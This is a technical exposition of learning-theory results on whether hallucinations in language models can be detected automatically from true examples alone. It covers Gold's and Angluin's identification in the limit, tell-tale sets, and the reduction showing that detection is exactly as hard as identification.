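# Impossibility and possibility results for automated hallucination detection

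## Learning a language from examples: the work of Gold and Angluin

A language model hallucinates when it produces a statement that reads well but is false. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked whether an algorithm can learn to tell whether a given model hallucinates. They proved that a detector shown only true statements can succeed exactly when a learner could work out from those statements which of the possible sets of truths is the actual one. This is rarely possible. A detector that also sees false statements, labelled as false, can always succeed.

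The result about true statements relies on a theory of learning that E. Mark Gold founded in 1967, partly out of interest in how children learn to speak. Dana Angluin proved its central theorem in 1980. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) survey forty years of work on the theory in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*. The theory takes its vocabulary from linguistics. A "language" is a set of sentences, and learning it means working out which set it is. The mathematics doesn't require these to be the grammatical sentences, and Karbasi and colleagues take them to be the true ones.

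### The learning game

The domain is the set of all statements, true or false, that anyone might make. It is countable, meaning that one can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on. A language is a subset of the domain, here the set of statements that are true in one possible world. A collection is a finite or infinite list L₁, L₂, L₃, … of candidate languages. The learner knows the list and can check whether any given statement belongs to any given candidate. One of the candidates is the target language K, but the learner does not know which.

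An adversary picks K from the collection and then picks an enumeration of K, which is an endless stream of true statements in which every member of K eventually appears. The adversary controls the order, and it may repeat statements or delay any statement for any finite number of steps. At each step the learner sees the next statement and names a candidate, but gets no feedback on the guess.

The learner identifies K in the limit if, from some finite step onward, it gives the same correct name for K at every step. It identifies the collection if it does this for every K in the collection and every enumeration of K. The same method of guessing must work in all these cases, so the adversary can choose a stream that exploits the method's weaknesses. A collection containing only one language is easy to identify, since the learner can name that language at every step without looking at the examples.

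The learner receives no signal that it has converged. Suppose the collection is all finite, non-empty languages, and the learner always guesses exactly the set of statements it has seen so far. Once every member of K has appeared, the guess is correct and stays correct. But a learner that has seen only the same forty statements over a million steps cannot rule out a forty-first. The step at which it converges depends on K and on the order of the examples, and in general, as Lange and colleagues note, no procedure can decide whether the learner has reached its final guess.

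### Gold's negative result

Gold proved that if a collection contains all finite languages and one infinite language, no learner can identify every language in it from true examples.

Suppose some learner could identify every candidate language, including the infinite language {s₁, s₂, s₃, …} and each finite language {s₁, …, sₙ}. An adversary shows s₁ repeatedly until the learner names {s₁}, then shows s₂ repeatedly until the learner names {s₁, s₂}, then moves on to s₃, and so on. Each stage n must end, because if it continued forever, the stream would enumerate {s₁, …, sₙ} and the learner would have failed to identify that language. The adversary therefore gets through every stage, and the whole stream enumerates the infinite language. But the learner names a different finite language at each stage, so it never settles on an answer and fails to identify the infinite language.

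Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, points out that the adversary who watches the learner's guesses is only a manner of speaking. A learner is a function from finite sequences of examples to guesses, so for any given learner, a stream of examples on which it fails exists as a fixed mathematical object, and the proof needs only that existence. Johnson gives the argument for any increasing chain of languages L₁ ⊂ L₂ ⊂ L₃ ⊂ … whose union also belongs to the collection.

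Johnson mainly corrects cognitive scientists' misreadings of the theorem, and two of the corrections matter here. First, the theorem covers every learner, including those with clever biases such as a preference for more general hypotheses. Some had thought Gold was describing one particular learner, unbiased and with unlimited memory. Second, the proof depends only on how the languages relate to one another, not on their internal structure, so the result does not come from the complexity of human grammar, as others had thought. An infinite collection in which no two languages share a member is easy to learn, however intricate each language is, because the first example identifies the language.

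The kind of example also matters. Gold proved that every countable collection is identifiable when the stream covers the whole domain and labels each statement true or false, a result that *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) restates.

### Overgeneralisation

True examples can refute some wrong guesses but not others. Suppose the learner guesses L. If K has a member outside L, that member will eventually appear and refute L. If L contains all of K and more, every example will lie in L. To refute L, the learner would have to find out that some statement in L is false, and an enumeration of K doesn't provide that information. Guessing a language that properly contains the target is called overgeneralisation.

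Karbasi and colleagues give a small example. The domain is the positive whole numbers, and Lᵢ is the set of multiples of i. Let K be L₂, the even numbers. When the number 2 appears, it rules out L₃, L₄ and every later candidate. No example ever rules out L₁, because it contains every number in the domain. A learner that crosses off the candidates ruled out and names the first one left will therefore always name L₁ instead of L₂.

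An obvious remedy is to name the smallest surviving candidate. This works well for multiples. After the examples 12 and 8, the smallest survivor is L₄, and after a 6 it is L₂, where the guess stays. Lange and colleagues call this idea the subset principle and remark that it is "easier said than done". In Gold's collection, the smallest survivor is always the finite set of examples seen so far, so a learner that follows the principle never names the infinite language, even when that is the target. If the learner instead switches to the infinite language, K may turn out to be finite, and then no later example will contradict the guess. The learner needs a way to tell when it can safely name a large language.

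### Angluin's condition

Angluin's answer was the tell-tale set. A finite set T is a tell-tale set for a language L in the collection if T is part of L and no language L′ in the collection satisfies

T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L.

In words, no smaller candidate lying wholly inside L contains all of T. Once every member of T has appeared, the learner can name L without any risk that the truth is a smaller language inside it. A collection meets Angluin's condition if every language in it has a tell-tale set, and her theorem is that a collection is identifiable in the limit exactly when it meets the condition. (For learners that have to be computer programs the condition needs an addition, which comes at the end of this section.)

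Other candidate languages can contain a tell-tale set T of L, provided that they are larger than L or only partly overlap with it. For example, the number 4 forms a tell-tale set for the multiples of 4, but it is also a multiple of 2. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) is therefore a little too strong when it informally describes a tell-tale set as a "fingerprint" that separates L from any other language containing T.

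To see that the condition is sufficient, suppose that every Lᵢ has a tell-tale set Tᵢ and that the learner has all these sets at hand. At step t it goes through L₁, …, Lₜ and names the first Lᵢ that passes two tests:

- every example so far lies in Lᵢ;
- every member of Tᵢ has already appeared among the examples.

If no candidate passes, it names L₁.

Let L_z be the first entry on the list that equals K. Its tell-tale set is finite and consists of true statements, so all of them have appeared after some step, and from then on L_z passes both tests. Only finitely many entries come before L_z. If K has a member outside one of these entries, Lⱼ, that member eventually appears and Lⱼ fails the first test from then on. Otherwise K lies properly inside Lⱼ, so Lⱼ is an overgeneralisation. K cannot then contain all of Tⱼ, because the definition of Tⱼ rules out such a smaller language. Some member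 of Tⱼ is therefore false and never appears, so Lⱼ never passes the second test. After finitely many steps, the learner names L_z and keeps that answer. It avoids every overgeneralisation without finding out that any particular statement is false.

The proof that the condition is necessary repeats Gold's argument with slightly more care, and Kalavasis and colleagues build a more general version of it. Suppose some language L in the collection has no tell-tale set. Then for every finite T ⊆ L, the collection contains a language that includes T and lies properly inside L. List the members of L as x₁, x₂, x₃, …. The adversary picks a language M₁ in the collection that contains x₁ and lies properly inside L, and enumerates M₁, starting with x₁, until the learner names it. The learner must eventually name M₁, or it fails on M₁. The adversary then adds x₂ to the examples used so far, picks a language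 M₂ in the collection that contains this finite set and lies properly inside L, and enumerates M₂, starting with x₂, until the learner names it. It continues in the same way with x₃ and so on. Every xₙ enters the stream and nothing from outside L does, so the stream enumerates L. But the learner names a language properly inside L at the end of every stage, so it is wrong infinitely often and fails on L.

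### Which collections meet the condition

In a finite collection of languages, every language L has a tell-tale set, meaning a finite subset T of L such that no candidate L′ satisfies T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L. This holds even if every language in the collection is infinite. For each candidate L′ that lies properly inside L, we can build T by picking one statement that belongs to L but not to L′. A collection of n languages requires at most n − 1 picks. If no candidate lies properly inside L, any single member of L will do. No L′ properly inside L can contain T, because T includes a statement missing from L′. A programmer could store all n tell-tale sets in the learner as a table, so a computable learner can succeed too. But the learner may never be able to confirm its answer. If one of two candidates lies properly inside the other and the learner correctly names the smaller, no example will ever rule out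 the larger.

The same reasoning covers many infinite collections. Angluin showed that a collection is identifiable whenever each statement belongs to only finitely many of its languages, a property called finite thickness. One example then leaves only finitely many candidates. The multiples have this property because a number has only finitely many divisors. The single number i is a tell-tale set for Lᵢ, because if Lⱼ contains i, then j divides i, so Lⱼ contains every multiple of i and cannot be smaller than Lᵢ. A learner that names Lₘ, where m is the smallest number seen so far, is right once the smallest member of K appears. The theorem of Karbasi and colleagues therefore implies that a detector for the multiples exists. They remark that none does, citing their theorem together with Angluin's, but that remark is mistaken. The mistake does not affect their theorem. The example does show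 that crossing off refuted candidates is not enough by itself.

The best-known positive case is Angluin's pattern languages. A pattern is a string of fixed letters and variables, and its language contains every string made by replacing each variable with a non-empty string, using the same replacement wherever that variable occurs. For example, if *x* is a variable, the pattern *axbx* produces *acbc* and *addbdd*. A four-letter string can only come from a pattern of at most four symbols, and there are finitely many such patterns apart from the names of the variables, so finite thickness holds. This depends on the replacements being non-empty. If variables can also be replaced by the empty string, arbitrarily long patterns can produce a short string. Daniel Reidenbach proved, after the question had been open for many years, that the resulting collection is not identifiable for several alphabet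 sizes.

The regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed finite memory can recognise, fail Angluin's condition. They include every finite language and many infinite ones, so Gold's result applies to them and to any family that contains them, such as the context-free languages. They also fail a weaker condition that Kalavasis and colleagues introduce, under which a smaller language may contain the tell-tale set as long as it misses only finitely many members of the larger one. Regular languages are far simpler than human languages, which is the main reason researchers read Angluin's theorem as bad news.

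Much simpler collections can also fail to be identifiable. Suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3, … and either all of them are true or exactly one is false. The candidates are then the set of all numbers and every set that omits a single number, which together form the all-or-all-but-one collection. The set of all numbers has no tell-tale set, because any finite set T leaves out some number i, and the candidate that omits only i contains T and lies properly inside the set of all numbers. Every other candidate has a tell-tale set, since no candidate lies properly inside it. Without the set of all numbers, the collection is identifiable. The learner names the candidate that omits the smallest number not yet seen, and its guess is correct once every number below the omitted one has appeared. If the set of all numbers is put back and is the target, this learner never settles on an answer,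 because the smallest number not yet seen keeps increasing.

### What a computable learner needs

The learner in the sufficiency proof was given all the tell-tale sets, but a computer program needs a way to obtain them. Gold required his learners to be computable. Much recent work drops this requirement, as *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) does explicitly, and identification then requires only that tell-tale sets exist. For computable learners, Angluin's theorem also requires a single program that, given i, prints the members of a tell-tale set for Lᵢ one by one. The program does not have to indicate when the list is complete.

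The learner then runs the same two tests, using whatever part of Tᵢ the program has printed within t steps. An overgeneralisation Lⱼ may pass for a while, because the part of Tⱼ printed so far happens to lie in K. Eventually the program prints a member of Tⱼ outside K, and the learner rejects Lⱼ for good, even though no example contradicted it.

A collection due to Lange and Zeugmann shows why a program that lists a tell-tale set may be unable to signal that the list is complete. For each computer program k, let Lₖ contain the strings made of k letters *a* followed by any number of letters *b*. If program k, run on its own number, halts after h steps, the collection also contains finite pieces of Lₖ, the longest of which stops at h letters *b*. A tell-tale set for Lₖ must then include a string with more than h of them. A program can list such a set by printing the string with no *b*, running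 program k, and, if it halts, printing the string with h + 1. But knowing that the list is complete requires knowing whether program k will ever halt, which no algorithm can decide for all programs. Lange and Zeugmann proved that a computable learner cannot succeed on this collection if it changes its guess only when an example contradicts it, so some overgeneralising along the way is unavoidable.

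The listing requirement is also necessary, since any successful computable learner can be used to produce the lists. To list a tell-tale set for Lⱼ, a program feeds the learner members of Lⱼ and searches for further members that make it change its guess. Whenever the program finds some, it appends them to the sequence, together with the next unused member of Lⱼ, and prints everything appended. If this went on forever, the sequence would enumerate Lⱼ while the learner kept changing its guess, which a successful learner cannot do. So after finitely many additions, no further members of Lⱼ can change the learner's guess, and the statements printed by then form a tell-tale set. If a candidate L′ properly contained in Lⱼ included all of them, the adversary could show them first and then the rest of L′. The learner would never change its guess, so the same guess would have to be correct for both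 L′ and Lⱼ, which is impossible because they differ.

Some collections have tell-tale sets that no program can list, and no computable learner can identify these collections. *The Synthesis of Language Learners* (1999) shows that the existence of tell-tale sets alone corresponds to a weaker kind of success called behaviourally correct learning, in which every guess from some step on describes K correctly, but the learner may keep switching between different descriptions. Karbasi and colleagues place no computational limits on their learners or detectors, so in their setting the existence of tell-tale sets determines whether a collection can be identified.

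## What it means to detect hallucination

In Gold's game, the learner has to identify K, the set of true statements. Karbasi and colleagues add a language model to the game, and the algorithm only has to decide whether that model hallucinates, which looks like an easier task.

### The detection game

As before, the adversary picks a target language K from the collection, along with an enumeration of K. It also picks an output set G, which contains everything the model under test can generate. G can be any subset of the domain, not just a candidate language, and stays fixed throughout the game.

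At each step the detector does three things:

- it sees the next true statement in the enumeration;
- it asks finitely many membership queries to G, each of the form "can the model say this?", and gets correct answers;
- it outputs 1 if it judges that everything in G is true, and 0 if it judges that G hallucinates.

Like Gold's learner, the detector can check whether a statement belongs to a given candidate language. It cannot query whether a statement belongs to K, and it receives no feedback on whether its verdicts were right.

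Write dₜ for the detector's output at step t. The detector succeeds if there is a finite step t* such that, for every t > t*,

dₜ = 1 if G ⊆ K, and dₜ = 0 otherwise.

The step t* can depend on K, G and the order of the examples. A collection allows detection in the limit if a single detector succeeds for every K in the collection, every G and every enumeration of K. This is the usual standard in the field. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2026) likewise requires all of a learner's guesses to be correct after some finite time.

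Detection is difficult because one detector must handle every case. For any fixed K and G, either "yes" or "no" is correct, so a program that always prints the correct answer succeeds. Detection is also easy if the collection contains only one language, because K is then known. At step t, the detector can query G about the first t statements in the domain and report a hallucination if it finds a member of G outside K. If the i-th statement is in G but not in K, the detector finds it by step i. When K is unknown, detecting hallucination is no easier than identifying K. The next section shows that a collection allows detection exactly when it is identifiable.

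### What the game represents

Karbasi and colleagues interpret the candidate languages as possible "worlds", each of which determines which statements are true. They concede that some real statements are neither clearly accurate nor clearly inaccurate, and the game does not represent these. The enumeration represents a model's training text, which they assume is all true. The detector gets no feedback because pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, mostly provides none.

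The output set G represents a finished model as a list of its possible outputs. The game leaves out prompts, one of several simplifications discussed in a later section. It also ignores how often the model produces each output, so a single falsehood makes G count as hallucinating, even if it appears only once in a billion outputs. By that standard, every language model in use probably hallucinates, and a detector that always output 0 would be right about all of them. To succeed in the game, however, a detector must also recognise a model that never outputs a falsehood. Karbasi and colleagues suggest future work on a looser task, in which the detector only has to report whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold.

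With membership queries to G, the detector can reliably determine whether the model could produce a given statement. A chatbot user has less information, because sampling the model's outputs reveals members of G one at a time but can't establish that the model would never say a particular thing.

### Hallucination and omission

A model hallucinates if G goes beyond K. If instead G misses part of K, the model omits something true, which is a different fault. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas call it "mode collapse" in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024): the model fails to capture the full range of the language. A model can have either fault, both or neither. Suppose the statements are the positive whole numbers and the true ones are the even numbers:

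| Output set G | Hallucinates? | Omits something true? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| even numbers | no | no |
| multiples of 4 | no | yes, for example 2 and 6 |
| all numbers | yes, for example 1 and 3 | no |
| multiples of 3 | yes, for example 3 and 9 | yes, for example 2 and 4 |

The detector has to report only what is in the middle column. A model with an empty output set never hallucinates, so the correct verdict on it is 1.

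Omission is easy to detect from true statements for any collection, and the algorithm doesn't need the list of candidates. It queries G about each new example and reports an omission as soon as one is missing from G. Any member of K that G lacks will eventually appear in the enumeration and trigger a report, and if G lacks nothing, the algorithm never reports an omission. If G is the multiples of 4, for instance, the algorithm reports an omission when it reaches the example 6.

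For hallucination, the corresponding evidence would be a statement that is in G but not in K. The detector can query whether a statement is in G. But an enumeration of K includes no statements labeled as false, and a statement that has not appeared yet may still appear later.

### A verdict on a model and a verdict on a statement

Users of a hallucination detector generally want to know whether a particular answer is false. The practical tools that Karbasi and colleagues review work at this level. SelfCheckGPT, by Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales, samples several responses from a model and relies on the fact that invented content tends to vary between them. A classifier by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell uses a model's internal states to judge whether a sentence is true. The detector in the game instead gives a verdict on the whole of G, and this difference greatly affects what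 is possible.

A very crude way to judge single statements is to call each one false until it appears among the examples, and true from then on. A true statement appears at some finite step, and the verdict on it is right from that step onward. A false statement never appears, so the verdict on it is right from the start. This rule is therefore eventually right about each individual statement. It works for every collection, including those that no learner can identify, and it doesn't use the list of candidates.

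A similar rule gives correct verdicts on whole models, provided that G is finite. At step t, the detector queries G about the first t statements in the domain. If it finds a member of G that has not yet appeared among the examples, it answers that G hallucinates. Otherwise it answers that G does not. There are two cases:

- If a finite G contains only true statements, then after some step the detector has found all of them and all of them have appeared. From then on it correctly answers that G does not hallucinate.
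- If G contains a false statement, the detector finds that statement at some step. It never appears among the examples, so from then on the detector correctly answers that G hallucinates.

The argument in the second case doesn't require G to be finite, so the rule can fail in the limit only when G is infinite and contains only true statements. For example, it fails when K and G are both the set of all positive whole numbers and the adversary shows every number twice: 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and so on. At step 10 the detector has seen the numbers 1 to 5 and finds that G also contains 6 to 10, so it reports a hallucination. At step 1,000 it has seen the numbers up to 500 and reports a hallucination again because G contains 501 to 1,000. It is wrong at every step from step 2 onward, since G contains nothing outside K.

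Every number in this example eventually appears, so the verdict on each number is eventually correct. But there is no step at which the verdicts on all the numbers are correct, and a verdict on an infinite output set needs such a step. The difficulty in the theorem of Karbasi and colleagues therefore concerns infinite output sets. No rule can avoid this difficulty for the all-or-all-but-one collection, in which either every numbered statement is true or exactly one is false.

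One could strengthen the single-statement task to match by asking for a classifier that, from a single finite step onward, judges every statement in the domain correctly. That task is exactly as hard as identification. A learner that has identified K can classify every statement by checking whether it belongs to the language named. Conversely, given such a classifier, a learner can name at step t the first candidate among L₁, …, Lₜ that agrees with the classifier on the first t statements in the domain. Once the classifier is right about every statement, the first correct candidate always agrees with it, and each of the finitely many earlier candidates eventually disagrees with it on some statement, so the learner settles on a correct name.

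The waiting rule, by contrast, has no practical value because it amounts to looking a statement up in the training text. Suppose a user asks whether 48,317 + 90,226 = 138,543. The sum is correct, but the rule labels it false unless it appears in the text seen so far. Only finitely many statements have appeared at any step, so if K is infinite, the rule is wrong about infinitely many true statements at every step. It corrects its verdict on a true statement only once that statement appears in the stream of truths, which is too late for the verdict to be useful.

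The version for finite output sets is no better. A model whose answers cannot exceed a fixed length has a finite output set, so the rule formally detects its hallucinations. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. Even if the model could produce only a tiny fraction of them, the rule would classify a truthful model as not hallucinating only after every one of its possible answers had appeared in the training text. Because the theory also covers infinite output sets, the rule does not count as a success in general.

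### A detector for the multiples

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their definition by letting Lᵢ be the set of multiples of i. The adversary again picks K = L₂, the even numbers. If the output set G is L₄, a detector should eventually answer that G does not hallucinate. If G is L₃, the detector should eventually answer that G does hallucinate, because L₃ contains odd numbers such as 3.

A detector exists for this collection, because the single number i is a tell-tale set for Lᵢ. Both versions of their preprint mistakenly remark that none exists. One such detector estimates K at each step as the set of multiples of g, the greatest common divisor of the examples so far. If K is Lᵢ, every example is a multiple of i, so g is always a multiple of i. Once i itself has appeared, g equals i and never changes. Often g reaches i sooner. For instance, if i is 2, the examples 6 and 4 are enough.

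To turn this estimate into verdicts, the detector follows the general recipe that Karbasi and colleagues give for making a detector out of a learner. At step t it queries G about the numbers 1 to t. If it finds a member of G that is not a multiple of g, it answers that G hallucinates, and otherwise that G does not. Suppose the enumeration of the even numbers begins 12, 24, 36, 60, 8, 6, 2:

| Step | Example | g | Does L₄ hallucinate? | Does L₃ hallucinate? |
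| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | no | no (wrong) |
| 2 | 24 | 12 | no | no (wrong) |
| 3 | 36 | 12 | no | yes |
| 4 | 60 | 12 | yes (wrong) | yes |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | no | yes |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | no | yes |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | no | yes |

For L₃, the first two verdicts are wrong because the detector has not yet queried any number that the model can output. At step 3 it finds the number 3 in G. Since 3 is not a multiple of 12, the verdict changes to "yes" and stays there, because 3 is not a multiple of 4 or 2 either. For L₄, the detector makes its mistake at step 4, when it finds the number 4 in G. It still assumes that only multiples of 12 are true, so it counts a true statement as false. The example 8 lowers g to 4 and corrects the verdict.

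Both verdicts are correct from step 5 onward, one step before the detector has the right estimate of K. So the detector can judge a particular output set correctly without knowing K. It also works for output sets outside the collection, such as the prime numbers or a random set of numbers, because it only queries G one number at a time.

The slip probably arises because no example ever rules out L₁, but that defeats only a learner that does nothing except eliminate refuted candidates. The theorems' proofs don't use the flawed example. The all-or-all-but-one collection would have worked instead, because it really has no detector.

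### Being right without knowing it

Nothing in the table marks step 5 as the point after which the verdicts are reliable. The detector cannot distinguish its wrong verdict on L₄ at step 4 from its right one at step 5. Its errors can last much longer than they do in the table, and they have two separate causes.

One cause is that the detector has searched only part of G. Let K again be the even numbers, and let G consist of the even numbers and 1,000,001. Once g has reached 2, the detector finds nothing wrong with this model until step 1,000,001, when it queries that number and changes its verdict permanently. Even a detector given K from the beginning would have this problem, because no finite number of queries can show that an infinite output set contains nothing outside K.

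The other cause is that the detector has seen only part of K. Suppose G is exactly the even numbers, and the adversary shows only multiples of 4 for the first million steps, starting with 4. From step 2 until the adversary shows a number such as 6, the detector mistakes the number 2 in G for a falsehood and answers that G hallucinates. A detector that knew K could be certain of a hallucination as soon as it found one, but a detector that doesn't know K may learn from a later example that the supposed falsehood was true.

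For the multiples, the detector can be certain only if g falls to 1. K must then be the set of all numbers, so no output set can hallucinate. As long as g is larger than 1, later evidence could overturn either verdict. The number of times the detector may still revise its estimate of K is limited, because each change in g reduces it to at most half its previous value. After a first example of 12, for instance, g can change at most three times. But the adversary decides when those changes happen and can postpone them for as long as it likes.

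Success in the limit is a lenient standard. Even if a detector meets it, the verdict at any given step may be wrong, so a developer could not rely on that verdict to certify that a model is truthful. A proof that no detector meets this standard is a strong result, because it also rules out every detector that would do better, such as one that announced when its verdict had become final.

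## Why true statements alone are not enough

Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector that sees only true statements exists for a countable collection of languages if and only if the collection is identifiable in the limit, which few interesting collections are. Detection is therefore as hard as identification, even though a detector only has to output yes or no, while a learner has to pick the right language from a list that may be infinite. By Angluin's theorem, both are possible exactly when every candidate language has a tell-tale set, a finite subset that is not contained in any smaller candidate inside that language. Generation, in which an algorithm only has to keep producing new true statements, is easier and is possible for every countable collection of infinite languages.

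The proof shows how to turn any learner into a detector and vice versa. Each conversion only runs the original algorithm and uses its outputs, so it doesn't depend on how that algorithm works.

### From a learner to a detector

Suppose some learner identifies every language in the collection, and number the statements in the domain x₁, x₂, x₃, …. At step t the detector does the following:

1. It passes the new example to the learner, which names a candidate L.
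2. It queries G about the statements x₁, …, xₜ.
3. It checks whether the members of G that it found all belong to L.
4. It outputs 1 if they do, and 0 if at least one does not.

From some step s onward, the learner correctly identifies K, so the detector compares G with the real set of truths. If everything in G is true, every member of G that the detector finds belongs to K, and the detector outputs 1 at every step from s onward. If G contains a hallucination, let xₘ be the first statement in the numbering that is in G but not in K. The detector queries xₘ at every step from m onward, so it outputs 0 at every step from the later of s and m onward.

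The previous section's detector for multiples used this construction, with the greatest common divisor of the examples acting as the learner. The detector uses only the set that the learner selects, so it doesn't matter if the learner keeps switching between two list entries that are the same language.

Karbasi and colleagues describe this conversion as efficient, and it adds little work. At step t, it makes t queries to G and at most t checks against the named candidate. However, if the learner is slow to settle on K, the detector may be equally slow to settle on its answer.

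### From a detector to a learner

For the other direction, suppose a detector works for the collection, and we want to use it to identify K. A learner receives only a stream of true statements and has no language model to test. But it does have a list of candidate languages, and since the detector must work for any output set, the learner can use a candidate in place of the model. For each query about whether the model can produce a statement, the learner checks whether the statement belongs to the candidate and returns the answer to the detector.

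At step t the learner considers L₁, …, Lₜ. It runs a separate copy of the detector on each of them, giving every copy the t examples seen so far. It then names the first candidate that passes two tests:

- every example so far belongs to the candidate;
- the detector outputs 1 for it, meaning that it finds no hallucination.

If no candidate passes, the learner names L₁.

The method works because a candidate equals K exactly when it omits no true statement and contains no false one. As the previous section explained, the examples reveal omissions in any collection, and the detector reveals falsehoods. The only difficult part of identification is therefore checking for false statements, which is hallucination detection.

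A small collection shows why the learner needs both tests. Suppose the collection contains, in order, the multiples of 4, all numbers, the multiples of 3, and the even numbers. Let K be the even numbers.

| Candidate | Do the examples eventually rule it out? | Does the detector eventually flag it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| multiples of 4 | yes, for example when 2 appears | no, everything in it is true |
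| all numbers | no, it contains every example | yes, it contains odd numbers |
| multiples of 3 | yes, for example when 2 appears | yes, it contains 3 |
| even numbers | no | no |

With the examples alone, the learner would discard the multiples of 4 and then name the set of all numbers forever. With the detector alone, it would name the multiples of 4 forever, because that set omits some truths but contains no hallucinations. With both, it eventually rejects the first three candidates and names the even numbers.

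To prove that this works for every collection, let L_z be the first entry on the list that equals K. Each entry before it differs from K in one of two ways:

- If an entry lacks some member of K, that member eventually appears among the examples, and the entry fails the first test from then on.
- Otherwise the entry contains all of K and something false as well. The copy of the detector running on it is playing a legitimate detection game, in which K is the target language and the entry is the output set. Since the output set hallucinates, the detector must output 0 from some step onward, and the entry fails the second test from then on.

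L_z contains every example. The copy of the detector running on L_z must eventually output 1 at every step, because L_z equals K and so contains nothing outside K. Only finitely many entries come before L_z, so after some step all of them have failed for good and L_z passes both tests. From then on, the learner outputs L_z.

The list must be in a fixed order because the learner may never finish rejecting wrong candidates. New ones enter at every step, and some may pass both tests by accident. These accidental passes do no harm once L_z passes, because the learner always names the earliest candidate that passes.

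Yes-or-no answers can also be as informative as the name of a language in this construction, because the detector has to work for every output set. The learner can therefore ask it about each candidate in turn, and the answers together identify K, which one answer about one output set would not do.

### Narrowing the set of models

Demanding less of the detector might avoid the theorem. Detection might be easier if G had to correspond to one of the possible worlds, instead of being any subset of the domain.

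If a collection allows detection whenever the output set G is one of the candidate languages, it allows detection for every possible G. The learner just described runs the detector only on candidate languages, so a detector that works only for those still produces a learner. The first conversion then turns that learner into a detector that works for any G.

The proof also shows that some other ways of simplifying the task don't make detection possible. Suppose the model under test is certain to produce every true statement, so the detector only has to determine whether it also produces false ones. The learner can still use a detector that works only in this case, because the examples remove every candidate that omits a true statement, whatever the detector outputs for it.

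Better access to the model doesn't help either. In the game, the detector can query G about only finitely many statements at each step. But the learner knows which candidate it is testing and could give the detector that candidate's position on the list, which completely describes G. A detector that needed this description could still be used to build a learner. In a collection that isn't identifiable, a detector can therefore fail even if it knows everything the model could output.

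Looking inside a real model could still be useful, since its internal states may carry information about which statements are true. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier uses such states, but they trained it on sentences that people had marked as correct or incorrect, which is information that the detector in the theorem lacks.

### A collection with no detector

So far the argument has been indirect. A detector would yield a learner, and for many collections no learner exists. We can also see directly how a detector fails on the all-or-all-but-one collection, where the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3, … and either all of them are true or exactly one is false. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, introduced a version of it that uses all the integers, and Kalavasis and colleagues restated it for the whole numbers.

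For example, let statement n be "this program gives the correct answer on input n", and suppose the program either works on every input or has a bug that affects exactly one. The detector sees only examples of inputs on which the program is correct, in any order. Suppose also that the language model under test generates every such statement, so G contains them all. Then the model hallucinates exactly when the program has a bug. Even if the detector knows all of this in advance, including what G is, it must determine from successes alone whether the program fails on some input.

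No detector can do this, because an adversary can defeat any given one as follows:

1. Show 1, 2, 3 and so on until the detector answers that G does not hallucinate.
2. Withhold the next number and show the numbers after it, in order, until the detector answers that G hallucinates.
3. Show the withheld number, then go back to the first instruction and continue with the numbers that have not yet appeared.

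If the adversary at some point waits forever under the first instruction, the stream contains every number. All the statements are then true, so the detector should settle on "no hallucination", but it never gives that answer during the wait and therefore fails. If the adversary instead waits forever under the second instruction, the stream contains every number except the withheld one, so it is a complete enumeration of a world in which that one statement is false. G hallucinates in this world, but the detector never reports it during the wait, so it fails in this case too.

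In the remaining case, every wait ends. The adversary then reveals each number it withholds, so every number appears and all the statements are true. The correct verdict is therefore "no hallucination". But the detector reported a hallucination at the end of each of infinitely many rounds, so here too it never settles on the correct verdict.

Charikar and Pabbaraju use essentially this strategy, withholding one number at a time, to prove that no algorithm can eventually generate exactly K for their version of the collection. They remark that the strategy also defeats any learner.

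To see the strategy at work, take a detector with a plausible rule. It reports a hallucination if the largest number seen so far is at least twice the smallest number not yet seen. The idea is that a number that has been missing for so long is probably false. If exactly one number is false, this detector settles on the right verdict, because all the smaller numbers eventually appear and the largest number seen keeps growing. If all the numbers are true and appear in increasing order, it never makes a mistake. The adversary produces the following stream:

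| Step | Example | Withheld | Does G hallucinate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | none | no |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | no |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | yes (wrong) |
| 4 | 2 | none | no |
| 5 to 8 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5 | no |
| 9 | 10 | 5 | yes (wrong) |
| 10 | 5 | none | no |
| 11 to 20 | 12 to 21 | 11 | no |
| 21 | 22 | 11 | yes (wrong) |
| 22 | 11 | none | no |

Next the adversary withholds 23, which leads to a false alarm at step 45, and then it withholds 47, which leads to another at step 93. The false alarms become rarer but never stop. As Johnson points out for Gold's proof, the adversary doesn't have to watch its opponent, because the rule determines the whole stream.

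This detector is wrong at only five of the first hundred steps, but the adversary can make it wrong far more often by waiting longer to reveal a withheld number after the detector reports a hallucination. At step 9 it could continue with 11, 12, 13 and so on up to a million before showing the 5, and the detector would report a hallucination the whole time. Any detector that is eventually right whenever one statement is false has this weakness. The adversary can keep withholding a number until wrong verdicts make up 99 per cent of the total, then reveal it and start again.

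Changing the rule doesn't help, because the adversary can adapt the stream to the new rule. If the detector waits a thousand times longer before it reports a missing number, the adversary can withhold numbers for a thousand times longer. If the detector decides after a hundred false alarms that everything must be true, the adversary can leave out the next number permanently, so that the detector is wrong from then on.

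Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a randomized detector is right with probability above one half at every step from some step onward. A deterministic detector could then output the more probable verdict at each step and be right from that same step onward, which is impossible by the earlier argument.

The argument also works for any other infinite output set. If G is the even numbers, for instance, the adversary withholds only even numbers. If G is finite, the rule from the previous section that waits for every member of G to appear succeeds. So in this collection, a detector built for one known output set can succeed exactly when that set is finite.

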